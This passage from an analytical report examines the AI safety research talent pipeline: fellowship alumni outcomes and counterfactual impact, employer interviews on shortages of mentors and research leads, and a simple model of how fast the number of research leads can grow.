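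Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, lists where some of its 129 alumni went but gives no overall rate. One of the listed destinations, Anthropic's fellowship, is more training. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* said that about 70 percent of recent fellows were continuing on funded extensions of up to six months.

On the last day of its May–June 2026 round, the engineering bootcamp ARENA surveyed all 26 people who finished. That was too early to learn much about their careers. Six had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but ARENA notes that all six had secured those jobs before the bootcamp began. Six others were in a hiring process.

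A few evaluators have looked participants up instead of relying on survey replies. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research did this for AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor. They traced 101 people from three of the camps and found that 48 had published something on AI or AI safety.

Staff at an introductory online course on alignment tracked the 342 people they admitted in 2022. Only 18 were working on AI safety when they joined. About two years later, the staff used public profiles and a survey to identify 123 who were working on it roughly full time. Leaving out the original 18, about a third of the participants had entered the field in that time. The course admitted three quarters of its applicants, so it was far less selective than the fellowships. These are the closest available data to a record of everyone from first entry, but they only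 track people until they start full-time work of any kind in the field, including work that isn't research.

| Program | People counted | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 200 in all | Autumn 2026 | Over 65% published; over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic |
| Astra (Constellation) | First cohort, size not given | Not given | Over 80% full time in AI safety |
| LASR Labs | Past cohorts, size not given | Not given | 90% went on to AI safety or security |
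| Pivotal | Recent fellows | Late 2025 | About 70% on funded extensions |
| ARENA | 26 | Last day of the program | 6 with full-time jobs, all arranged beforehand |
| AI Safety Camp (Holton and Yagudin) | 101 | After the camp, time varies | 48 published on AI or AI safety |
| Introductory online course | 342 | About two years later | 123 full time in AI safety, up from 18 |

### Taking a second fellowship

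Some fellows go on to do another fellowship. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine programs, including MATS, Pivotal and several that focus on policy. Of these fellows, 72 (11.1 percent) had done another fellowship afterwards, and 12.4 percent had done one before.

Fellows appear to move through the programs in an informal order. Of the MATS fellows, 15.1 percent had done another fellowship first and 6.9 percent did one later. At ERA, a research fellowship covering technical and policy work, 9.5 percent had done another first and 20.2 percent did one later. On the technical side, the most common direct moves were between MATS and SPAR, a part-time remote program that pairs newcomers with mentors for three months.

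Clay thought that so much repetition looked inefficient. One reader replied that about 10 percent of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and compared these returning fellows to undergraduates who do several internships. The comparison seems reasonable, because a fellowship provides money and mentorship during a career change, and some people will need six months of both instead of three.

Repeating a program adds little to the average lag. If one fellow in nine does a second three-month program, the average across all fellows rises by about ten days. For the fellows who repeat, the lag grows by three months plus the wait for a place.

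The share of alumni who do a second fellowship is probably higher than 11 percent, because the profiles include people who were still in their first, and people often leave less prestigious programs off LinkedIn. Clay estimates that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. One reader pointed out that Clay had found 218 people from MATS when the program claimed 446, and suspected that many of the missing had left AI safety and no longer mentioned it. The missing profiles also make Clay's preliminary estimate that 80 percent of alumni still work in the field less reliable. He produced that estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment of what counted as AI safety, and describes it as a rough indication.

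### Why jobs and papers don't measure independence

None of these programs measured the fourth milestone, an independent project. The closest figure is the 29 percent of MATS respondents who were researching alignment independently in 2024, but that describes their working arrangements. A survey would use the same category for one alumnus who had applied for years to every AI safety position that fit their constraints and found living on short-term grants too stressful, and for another who had ten project ideas and planned to start with the quick ones.

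Having a job is weak evidence that a researcher can work independently. A company can employ a good contributor for years without that person ever becoming independent. Employment also depends on things unrelated to ability. Fellows in the MATS extension, for example, worried about visas and about how few openings there were outside the San Francisco Bay Area. A researcher could become independent and still spend months looking for work.

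Publications show that a project was finished, but usually not who made the decisions. At LASR Labs, three or four people write each paper with an experienced supervisor. The program also helps participants evaluate a set of possible projects in the first week. LASR Labs says that learning to tell which projects are promising often takes many years.

MATS alumni also credit the program with help that has little to do with independence. In the 2025 survey, 32 people said it had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 said it had given them professional connections, and 21 said they had got a reference from their mentor. A reference may bring someone a job offer six months sooner without making them a better researcher, in which case the fellowship would shorten the lag to the third milestone but not the lag to the fourth.

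Surveys could measure independence better by asking alumni who chose the question for their latest project, who decided whether to continue when the results were poor, and whether anyone outside the project has used the work. Mentors could answer the same questions about their former fellows, which would reveal people who overrate their own independence.

### What alumni would have done without the program

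Programs that choose people who are already likely to succeed would be expected to have high success rates. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 program, and Pivotal accepts about 3 percent of applicants. If 80 of 100 fellows are working in the field two years later, but 70 of them would have got there anyway, the program has added 10 people to the field, plus whatever time it saved the other 70. That saved time is what matters for the training lag, and success rates don't measure it.

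In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and people who hadn't written that paper might have written another. Ten percent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. Some alumni also named drawbacks, including one who thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job.

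ARENA's participants estimated that they would have needed about 9.6 weeks to learn on their own what the bootcamp taught them in five. One of them told ARENA that the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than the speed. Without the bootcamp, that person might not have learned the material.

People are poor judges of what they would have done without a program, so it helps to have someone else look at their histories. Holton and Yagudin made the most serious attempt at this for AI Safety Camp. Of the 101 people they traced, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project itself. They then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

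Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 replies. Four people called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research, and eight more said it nudged them in a direction they were already going. Those four are 17 percent of respondents, or 1.6 percent of all 249 participants if the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply. The researchers estimated the true share at 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence. The camp's organizers commissioned the study, and Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, but the estimate is modest enough that it doesn't seem inflated.

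A different method gave a similar number for the online course. Of the 105 people who moved into AI safety after joining, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to. The staff believed that most of the other 20 would not be in the field without the course. Those people make up at most 6 percent of everyone admitted.

In both cases, the counterfactual effect is much smaller than the success rate. Seventeen of the 24 people in the camp survey worked on AI safety or had side projects in it, and about a third of the course's newcomers had moved into the field, but most of them were already heading that way. The counterfactual estimates cover only whether people entered the field. Neither evaluation measured how much sooner people entered if they would have done so anyway, and this speedup is probably the main benefit a selective fellowship like MATS can offer. Counting people also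 ignores how unevenly they contribute. After its summer 2023 program, MATS thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows accounted for most of its impact.

The obvious comparison for MATS alumni is with applicants who just missed a place. When the program accepted about 15 percent of applicants, its co-lead Ryan Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers. In his view, the realistic alternative to MATS is for junior researchers to apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answers their emails.

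MATS has the data to make this comparison. In the summer 2026 round, it offered places to roughly 120 people and put about 63 others on a waiting list. Its analysts found that the information in applications explains at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rate fellows, so luck probably plays a large part in who gets in. MATS could follow both groups for two or three years and record when each person first published, found a paid research job and finished a project of their own.

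With groups of that size, MATS could reliably detect only a large difference, of around 20 percentage points in the share who reach a milestone by a given date. The comparison also wouldn't be perfectly fair, because mentors use work tests and interviews to rank applicants. And many people on the waiting list would join another fellowship, so MATS would learn more about how much faster its fellows progress than Pivotal's or Anthropic's than about how they would have fared without a fellowship.

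## What employers say about the shortage of mentors and research leads

Alumni surveys can show how many fellows found research jobs, but employers can better explain why the others didn't. MATS interviewed employers in early 2024 and again in late 2025. By the second round, technical organizations were complaining that they had too few senior researchers to supervise the juniors who wanted to join.

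### Two rounds of interviews

MATS began the first study to check the common claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leadership. yams and colleagues spoke to 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts, for 30 minutes to two hours each. They found the claim partly right. It applied mostly to mid-sized organizations, and even there, people skills often mattered more than scientific insight. Small organizations had usually formed around a founder's ideas and had plenty to work on.

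Employers' other needs also depended on their size. Safety teams at the largest AI companies had long lists of experiments to run, so they wanted experienced Iterators who could handle an enormous codebase. Organizations with fewer than ten staff wanted Iterators too, but rarely another Connector. One interviewee said the field already had a lot of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. At around 20 staff, organizations began to need Amplifiers to manage people and projects. A member of the interviewing team later said a typical request was for 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

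For the second study, Teichman interviewed 23 people in the last quarter of 2025. They worked at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most had founded an organization or led a team or program. He concentrated on technical work and spoke to fewer people in governance.

| | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterators | In demand almost everywhere | Still in strong demand, but employers want more research taste |
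| Connectors | Few organizations want more | Most technical organizations expect to value them more within two years |
| Amplifiers | The top need at organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Demand is growing, especially in governance |
| Senior people who can supervise | Scarce mainly at mid-sized organizations | A major limit on growth at technical organizations |

Some of these changes may reflect who MATS spoke to. The reports don't name the interviewees or count how many gave each answer, and a summary of their shared views can hide differences. After the first report, for example, an Anthropic employee objected that the company's interpretability team considered managers its most important hires, ahead of Iterators. MATS also asked only existing organizations in both studies. One reader thought asking them how many Connectors they needed was like asking a company how many CEOs it wanted.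 MATS never formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up, though Teichman's impression is that the three types remain useful.

MATS trains researchers and raises money for that work, so it benefits if people believe employers depend on fellowships to find staff. It is also the source of much of the other published evidence. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field and warned that most of it relied on a few prolific sources, above all MATS and its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd.

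Evidence from outside MATS supports the general claim that skilled people are scarce. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wanted to make its team of 35 many times larger. METR could raise the money and was offering salaries of up to $503,000 but couldn't find enough people.

Several American lawmakers want independent auditors to check AI companies, which would add to the demand. A Massachusetts bill would require an outside evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reported that too few people had the skills for this work and that training more could take longer than many realize. The auditors would presumably compete with METR and the AI companies for the same experienced people. Neither account has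 much detail on supervision, so the explanation for the shortage still comes mostly from MATS.

### How a lack of supervisors limits junior hiring

In Teichman's explanation, a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of supervision falls. An organization that has reached this limit can't solve the problem by hiring more juniors, even if it has the money. It therefore looks for people who need very little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute immediately. The juniors it turns away lose a chance to learn from senior colleagues, so fewer of them become senior and the shortage continues.

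Teichman's interviewees described most of this process, but the last step is an inference. Some of the people the interviewees reject will learn elsewhere, such as in a doctorate or a second fellowship, but they reject a lot of people. Zurek expected research fellowships to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, when the field had only recently passed a thousand full-time workers.

Employers who can't risk a bad hire want strong evidence about each candidate. Teichman heard that the best evidence is having worked with the person, or hearing from a trusted colleague who has. This counts for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Fellowships help newcomers partly because a well-known researcher gets to watch them work for three months. Someone who has learned just as much alone may wait longer for a first job because no one can vouch for them.

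In January 2026, Kidd described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* how stretched some managers already were. He said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, while the nonprofit FAR AI and MATS itself were doubling. He also said that people at OpenAI were managing 10 to 20 others, and he believed one manager on the Anthropic team had 18.

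Judging by these numbers, the limit on supervision isn't fixed, since employers can exceed it by giving each person less attention. A manager who met 18 people in pairs, as Neel Nanda does with his fellows, would spend 13 and a half hours a week in meetings. That leaves time for other work, but probably not for reading everyone's code or helping anyone who is badly stuck, so new hires on such a team have to be fairly independent already.

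According to Kidd, fast-growing teams ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management, and whether they could soon manage others. In effect, these employers want a future research lead even when they are filling a first research job. Kidd told Into AI Safety that MATS similarly picks the applicants it can turn into research leads and field-builders fastest, rather than those it could help most.

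The same pressure explains why employers can have hundreds of applicants and still find hiring hard. Kidd said employers have the money and a clear need, but that many people who have done a moderate amount of retraining fall short of what these employers want.

Factors other than supervision also limit hiring. Some larger organizations told Teichman that they had the capacity to take on more people but that internal headcount rules prevented it. Frontier AI companies also treat safety research and putting safeguards into products as separate jobs. Engineers who work on safeguards have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions, and they can't really practice this anywhere else. The companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers. A fellow who wants one may need years of ordinary software experience, even after a good fellowship.

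### Why three months is often too short

Neither study directly addresses how long researchers take to become independent. The closest evidence is employers' complaint that three-month projects are often too short to tell independent researchers from those who need close supervision. That complaint is about how long employers need to recognize an independent researcher, which may be longer than the person needed to become one. Some fellows can probably work alone before they arrive, and others still depend on their mentor when they leave.

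The complaint makes sense because a three-month fellowship usually has time for only one substantial project, and its success may depend heavily on the mentor. Suppose that 50 of 100 fellows could run a good project alone. With close supervision, 40 of those 50 write a good paper, and so do 30 of the other 50. Only 57 percent of the fellows with a good paper can then work independently, which is little better than the 50 percent an employer would get by choosing at random. Now suppose that all 70 run a second project without supervision, and that 20 of the independent researchers succeed but only three of the others do. Of the 23 who succeed twice, 87 percent can work independently. However, an employer who hires only from this group misses 20 people who could work alone but whose second project happened to fail.

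Some employers therefore want to watch candidates for longer, and in realistic conditions, before hiring them, though they didn't tell Teichman how much longer. The MATS extension seems well suited to this. MATS has some incentive to say so, but it has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of its main three-month program, which makes the finding more believable.

Other employers suggested the opposite, a work trial of about four weeks. They thought trials could screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Only three four-week trials fit into a 12-week fellowship, so the rest of the increase would have to come from taking more people at once.

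The two proposals would test different abilities. In four weeks, an employer can learn whether someone codes well, takes criticism and gets on with the team, but if three months is too short to identify independent researchers, so is four weeks. Short trials could help good contributors get a first job sooner, especially those without a well-known mentor, and the employer could find out over the next year who can lead a project. The trials would be hard on people who can't easily leave a job for a month.

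Mentors could also provide better information without making anything longer. Teichman's interviewees found ordinary academic references almost useless, because every professor describes their students as brilliant. They wanted safety researchers to rate fellows separately on qualities such as research taste, speed and independence. The ratings would help only if mentors were honest about people whose careers they wanted to support.

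### Why employers expect fewer junior jobs

Nanda thinks that language models have helped his fellows learn faster, but Teichman's interviewees said that AI helped senior engineers much more than juniors at work. Teams at some frontier companies said that AI had completely changed their processes in three years, and they were moving toward agents that build entire features by themselves. Senior engineers got more out of these agents because they could recognize a badly designed program and tell the agent how to fix it. Juniors often accepted code that ran but was so tangled that someone later had to rewrite it.

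A tool can teach a beginner quickly and still be worth more to an expert, and employers compare beginners with experts when deciding whom to hire. If one senior researcher with several agents can run the experiments that once needed three juniors, the senior researcher has less reason to take on juniors, particularly when supervising them takes time.

Organizations told Teichman that they expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, or between late 2027 and late 2030. They expected to place more value on research taste, strategic judgment, working with people and directing AI systems. Someone who started preparing in December 2026 and, like the hypothetical Marta, took 22 months to find a job would find it in October 2028, within that period.

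Most of the technical organizations thought Connectors would become more valuable, because someone still has to decide what AI agents should investigate. But Kidd expected Amplifiers to be the most sought-after type within a year or two, because technical skill would matter less and managing people would matter more. Both predictions assume that AI will take over execution before it acquires good judgment. Experiments comparing AI systems with researchers can test this assumption better than interviews can.

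Kidd was also more hopeful about young people. He pointed out that the best tools are so new that nobody has decades of experience with them, and a recent graduate who uses them every day may be ahead of an older engineer who doesn't. Some companies had already changed their coding interviews to allow AI assistance. Graduates could lose that advantage once everyone uses the tools, and learning to spot a bad experiment still takes years.

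If the employers are right, new researchers will probably have to train longer before their first paid job. A company can now hire someone to run experiments and let them develop research taste by making small decisions every day. If agents run the experiments, the company may want people who already have taste. New researchers would then have to become nearly independent before anyone paid them, by learning in fellowships or on their own projects. Agents would speed up those projects, but no one in either study knew whether checking an agent's experiments teaches as much as running one's own.

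### The demand for research managers

Research managers could take some pressure off mentors by handling the parts of supervision that don't require great scientific judgment. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, mostly talks with fellows and their mentors, helps fellows stay productive, and discusses what they might do after the program. His colleague Jeffrey Heninger says some fellows want to discuss technical details, while others need a schedule or someone to talk to about the stress.

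Fellows estimate that they get 18 percent more done because of their research manager. For a manager with about six fellows, that adds up to roughly one extra fellow's work. Filan thinks it's plausible, but not obvious, that these figures can be taken at face value. They are based on fellows' own guesses, and he gave them in an announcement that MATS was hiring research managers. Even if the 18 percent figure is right, it means about two extra weeks of work over a 12-week program, which is useful but doesn't show that fellows become independent sooner.

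An ordinary manager at a growing organization may make a bigger difference. In 2024, a member of the MATS interviewing team estimated that each new manager makes room for another five to ten Iterators. If so, hiring one manager could let an organization offer several people their first research job. Some organizations promote their own researchers to manager, which avoids a difficult search but takes those researchers away from research.

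In January 2026, *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, a post by 80,000 Hours, called research management a substantial bottleneck. Good candidates are scarce because the job requires some knowledge of safety research, management experience and good people skills, and people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. The post drew on a conversation with Kidd, so it isn't fully independent confirmation, though 80,000 Hours said other leaders in the field had told it similar things.

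It is unclear how much research experience the job needs. 80,000 Hours says that project managers and executive coaches can do it very well without being great researchers. Filan and his colleagues say that friendliness and support aren't enough, and that research managers often have advanced degrees in technical subjects. The answer probably depends on whether the mentor only helps a fellow keep to a plan, which a coach can do, or must also notice when the plan is bad.

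Research managers can only partly reduce the shortage of research leads. They can take over scheduling and morale, which gives a mentor time for more fellows, but the mentor still has to supply the scientific judgment. Google has a version of this arrangement, with separate people managers and research leads.

The field has no established way to train research managers. Kidd told Into AI Safety that the field now has more programs for people who want to found AI safety organizations than for Amplifiers. Relatively few MATS alumni have gone into this work, and many people who do are former researchers who burned out or wanted more contact with others, as he did. Concern about status may discourage some others. Members of his team have told him that when they said they worked in operations, people's faces fell.

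### Whether cautious hiring causes the shortage

Some candidates and recruiters think employers have made the shortage worse. Of the 18 experienced professionals who described trying to enter AI safety, seven criticized how cautiously organizations hire. Some employers had said they would rather leave a job empty than risk hiring the wrong person. The professionals found this odd in a field where funders give grants to very speculative projects and people believe there is little time.

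Some evidence from employers supports their view. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 applicants per round who appeared ready to advance, which doesn't suggest a shortage of talent. Another person, who matched candidates with organizations, had to screen people for taste and judgment although nobody had defined either. Without clear criteria, employers may reject good applicants and conclude that there were none.

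Employers can reply that applications are misleading. One organization found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. A bad hire is also a serious problem for a team with few supervisors, because the person who needs the most help takes supervision away from everyone else.

Both sides are probably right. Caution makes sense for each organization, which suffers all the harm from a bad hire but gets only part of the benefit when it trains someone who later leads a team elsewhere. The field loses more from this caution, since no one gains experience in a job that stays empty for eight months. These complaints are mostly about operations, communications and management, though, and research hiring may work differently. A slow search for a head of operations could still hold up researchers' careers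 if the organization can't grow until it fills the post.

The best sign that research training is too cautious comes from the fellowships. Zurek found that many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and that many also leave places unfilled. Staff may have only minutes for each application, and even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. A program with empty places could admit a few more of the people it was unsure about if it had mentors for them.

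## How supervision limits the growth in research leads

A shortage of supervisors can ease over time, because some of the people they train will later supervise others. How quickly it eases depends on how many people each supervisor trains, how many of those become research leads, and how long that takes them.

### Serial and parallel bottlenecks

Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, called contributors a "serial bottleneck" and research leads a "parallel bottleneck". He didn't explain the terms, but the rest of the memo suggests that a shortage of contributors makes each project take longer, while a shortage of leads limits how many projects the field can pursue at once. If a lead with one engineer hires three more, their project may finish a year sooner, but a second line of research can't start until someone is able to lead it.

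Kidd wanted more lines of research running at once, partly because AGI might arrive before the existing teams could finish. Nobody knew which approach would work, so he also wanted approaches that wouldn't all fail for the same reason. He thought organizations should stay small because those that grew beyond what their research managers could handle would lose focus.

His evidence that the shortage was of research leads came from a few cases. Redwood Research had shrunk, partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had barely hired for a long time, then hired five people right after one particular researcher joined. Few people had founded alignment organizations despite enormous interest in the subject.

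Contributors seemed much easier to produce than leads. Other people could copy bootcamps like ARENA at scale, because the machine-learning tutors these programs depend on are plentiful. Leads need their own view of how AI could cause harm and how their research would prevent it, and they have to revise that view when the technology changes. They also have to judge research that might make AI more dangerous as well as safer. Alignment has few clear right answers to learn from, so Kidd thought newcomers would develop these abilities fastest under an experienced mentor and among other researchers. Producing new leads therefore depends mainly on existing ones.

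The memo was a list of points for discussion, and MATS's interviews in early 2024 only partly supported its claim about leads. Kidd has since shifted his emphasis, arguing in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives founders and field-builders too little status compared with researchers, and that this slows the growth of research organizations. He admitted that he had less evidence than he would like and a personal interest in the conclusion. In 2026, MATS wrote on its *Founding & Field-Building* page that there were more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them. People who can build a team around an idea may now be scarcer than people with ideas.

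### Do alignment researchers stack?

Earlier in 2023, MIRI's Nate Soares had argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", which undercuts the case for more leads. Researchers stack if quadrupling a highly skilled team lets it finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In Soares's experience, each new researcher with real vision pursued a new direction and did little to speed up anyone else. He had tried several ways of getting people who could lead research to work in the same direction, and failed. He guessed that collaborators and support staff could make one such researcher about twice as fast.

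Soares agreed with Kidd that leads work in parallel, but doubted that this brings a solution much closer. In what he called a crappy toy model, every researcher's approach succeeds after 30 years of work, so the field needs 30 years from when the first researcher started, however many others join. He didn't blame the researchers for this. He thought many fields begin with people wandering off alone, and that later generations follow whoever found something.

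Readers replied that some approaches will take less time than others, so trying more of them raises the chance that one finishes early. The size of this gain depends on how much the times vary. Suppose ten leads start ten approaches, each of which takes 30 years on average. If every approach takes exactly 30 years, the first solution arrives in year 30, as Soares said. If each approach has the same chance of success every year, the first solution arrives after three years on average, as if the researchers did stack. Real research presumably falls somewhere between these cases. If each approach needs ten years of groundwork and then has a steady chance of success that averages another 20 years, the first of the ten takes 12 years on average.

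Most approaches may also fail, in which case extra research leads mainly raise the odds that someone is pursuing one that works. If each approach has an independent 10 percent chance of working, ten leads pursuing different approaches have about a 65 percent chance that at least one will work. Failed approaches still help a little, since later researchers can read about them before choosing a direction.

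Soares's argument is strongest for Connectors. The work of several Iterators probably combines better, and much of the field's current work is experimental. But if he is even partly right about leads, the training lag matters more, because a new lead who starts a separate 12-year path five years late can't make up the lost time.

### A simple growth model

The model below uses round numbers to illustrate how the inputs interact. Each research lead trains k people a year. A share p of them become leads τ years after they start training. Leads stop supervising at a rate a, either because they leave the field or because they take a different kind of job.

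People who become leads this year started training τ years ago, so their number depends on how many leads there were then. If L(t) is the number of leads at time t, the field gains p·k·L(t − τ) leads a year and loses a·L(t). When leads grow at a steady rate r, there were fewer of them τ years ago by a factor of e^(−rτ). Dividing the gains and losses by the current number of leads gives

r + a = p·k·e^(−rτ)

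and the number of leads doubles every 0.69/r years.

Suppose no one leaves (a = 0), each lead trains two people a year (k = 2), and one in ten trainees becomes a lead (p = 0.1). If becoming a lead takes one year, the number of leads doubles about every 4.1 years. If it takes three years, the number doubles every 5.2 years. If it still takes three years but one in five trainees becomes a lead, the number doubles every 3.3 years. That is faster than with one in ten and no delay at all (3.5 years), so over the long run programs would gain more from doubling the share of trainees who become leads than from training the same share faster.

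Over a short period the order reverses. The table starts with 100 leads and nobody in training.

| Share who become leads | Delay | Doubling time | Leads after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 years | 5.2 years | 100 | 140 | 272 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 year | 4.1 years | 142 | 199 | 463 |
| 1 in 5 | 3 years | 3.3 years | 100 | 180 | 509 |

A three-year delay means no new leads for three years, whatever share of trainees eventually succeed. The one-year delay produces more leads than the higher share for almost eight years. For anyone who expects AGI before 2030, the delay therefore matters much more than the doubling times suggest. In the real field, some people already partway through training will become leads sooner, but an expansion that begins now can't add to their number.

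Departures also slow growth. If 10 percent of leads stop supervising each year, the doubling time in the slowest case rises from 5.2 years to 10.7. The number of leads grows only if p·k is greater than a, however short the delay is.

In the equation, training four people a year instead of two has the same effect as doubling the share who become leads. In practice, leads have limited time, so taking on more trainees probably lowers that share. If doubling the number of trainees halves the share, the lead does more work without producing any more leads.

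### How many people each mentor trains

MATS publishes enough figures to estimate k for its own mentors. The table uses MATS's pages for *Summer 2022* and the two most recent summers, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*, along with the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues.

| Program | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
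| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (announced beforehand) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

Some accounts give MATS 50 to 60 mentors per program and others about 100 because they describe different programs. MATS had 57 mentors in summer 2025 and announced 100 for summer 2026. It has also used "more than 100" for the total over its first four years.

The number of fellows per mentor at MATS has fallen by almost three quarters. Each mentor may be taking fewer people, but MATS has also used co-mentors more. In its largest group of mentors, which includes researchers from Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI, a project has one primary mentor and sometimes others who join its meetings. If two mentors share two fellows, the ratio is one fellow per mentor, even though both mentors may attend every meeting.

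These figures are per program, while k is per year. A mentor who took 1.2 fellows in each of MATS's three annual programs would train 3.6 a year, and one who took part once would train 1.2. The number of fellows also varies enormously between mentors. Neel Nanda takes about 16 a year and had worked with around 60 by the time MATS advertised its summer 2026 program. One of those fellows, Arthur Conmy, has become a mentor himself, as in the model. He offered places of his own in the same program and planned to interview people from Nanda's trial whom Nanda couldn't take.

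Willing mentors are not especially scarce. For summer 2025, MATS received 115 applications from prospective mentors, about twice the number of mentors it used. Some applicants may have withdrawn or attracted no suitable fellows, but MATS could probably have added mentors by accepting weaker ones. That would nominally increase k but might lower p.

Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. Kidd told donors that each additional fellow cost $40,800. If one fellow in ten became a research lead, each new lead would cost about $408,000 in fellowship places, not counting mentors' time or later training. That is less than the top salary METR was offering an experienced employee. In the same appeal, Kidd said MATS wanted to start a one-to-two-year residency for senior researchers, which might add more leads than another round of beginners.

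### Fellows, applicants and the size of the field

Across all programs, there are now very many trainees relative to researchers. According to 80,000 Hours, Constellation and Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, estimated about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives a similar estimate of 2,000 to 2,500, though both estimates may draw on the same programs' figures.

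A public tally from September 2025 counted about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety, up from around 300 in 2022. At MATS's summer 2025 ratio, 2,000 fellows would need nearly 1,200 mentor places a year, twice the number of people in that tally. Many mentors must therefore take part more than once a year, supervise more fellows than MATS mentors do, or come from outside the field the tally covered. Some are probably quite junior. If the typical fellow has a less experienced mentor than MATS fellows do, figures for MATS alumni will overstate how many fellows go on to lead research.

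Fellowships accept so few applicants that the model can safely leave out the supply of beginners. But a single program's acceptance rate understates the share of applicants who get in somewhere, because people can apply to several. Someone with an independent 3 percent chance at each of five programs would have a 14 percent chance of getting into at least one. Acceptance rates also don't measure how many rejected applicants would have become leads.

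Between 2010 and 2025, the number of technical researchers in the tally grew by about 21 percent a year, doubling every 3.6 years. If that continued while the number of leads doubled every 5.2 years, there would be about 1.8 times as many people per lead after a decade. Employers' complaints about supervision are consistent with a growing shortage of leads, but the tally also contains weak evidence against one. The number of technical organizations grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, at 24 percent a year. Every research organization needs at least one person to set its direction, so the number of leads may have kept pace. However, the tally counts one-person projects and Anthropic's safety teams as one organization each, so the number of organizations is a poor measure of supervision at the places that hire most.

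The tally is rough. Its compiler used an AI search tool to find organizations, then estimated their staff from their websites. One academic said that his center had about 18 technical researchers rather than the ten listed, and that the list left out many Chinese groups and university researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety. The tally also counts people at organizations that mostly support research. In *PSA*, two safety researchers said that surprisingly little of the field's work is aimed directly at aligning superintelligent AI. The number of people who could supervise a new alignment researcher may be much smaller than 600.

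### How many become leads, and how many stay

The best available clue to p comes from mentors' predictions. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked mentors what each of 56 fellows could achieve. They thought 77 percent could be first author of a paper at a top conference, 41 percent could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16 percent could found an AI safety research organization.

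Founding a research organization is a strict test, since many leads join an existing team. But mentors were judging ability, and many people who could found an organization never do. The share of MATS alumni who have founded organizations or teams, 10 percent, is a similar proxy based on what people did, though some of those organizations don't do alignment research. The model's p of 0.1 is therefore a reasonable guess for MATS, but it could easily be too high for 2,000 fellows at programs of all kinds.

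Figures for MATS alumni in general hint at how often research leads leave the field. MATS reports that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, down from 80 percent of its pre-2025 alumni. The drop might mean that people are leaving, or only that the newest alumni are still looking for jobs. If every alumnus had joined the field and a quarter had left after an average of two years, about 13 percent would be leaving each year. But some of that quarter probably never joined, and established leads have more reason to stay than new fellowship graduates. On the other hand, leads have better offers elsewhere and can stop training people without leaving the field, for example by moving to product safeguards.

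### The comparison with academic science

Academic science has been training students to lead research groups for longer than alignment has. In American biomedicine, the usual marker of independence is a first major research grant from the National Institutes of Health. In recent years, scientists with a PhD have typically received one in their early forties, perhaps 18 years after starting the doctorate. The path is shorter in computer science, where some people start their own group soon after a four- to six-year PhD.

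If each lead takes on two trainees a year and one in ten becomes a lead, the number of leads would double every 6.5 years with a six-year delay and every 10.9 years with an 18-year delay. If alignment resembled either field, even the model's three-year delay would be too short.

The comparison probably exaggerates the delay. In 1980, biomedical scientists got their first major grant in their mid-thirties. Their successors get it later, but they are unlikely to be slower learners. They wait longer for jobs and grants, and many could have run a laboratory years earlier, so the age at first grant reflects waiting as well as training. An experiment on cells or animals can take months, whereas many experiments on language models take hours or days, so alignment researchers get more practice per year. The comparison also counts from different starting points, since many fellows arrive with research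 experience.

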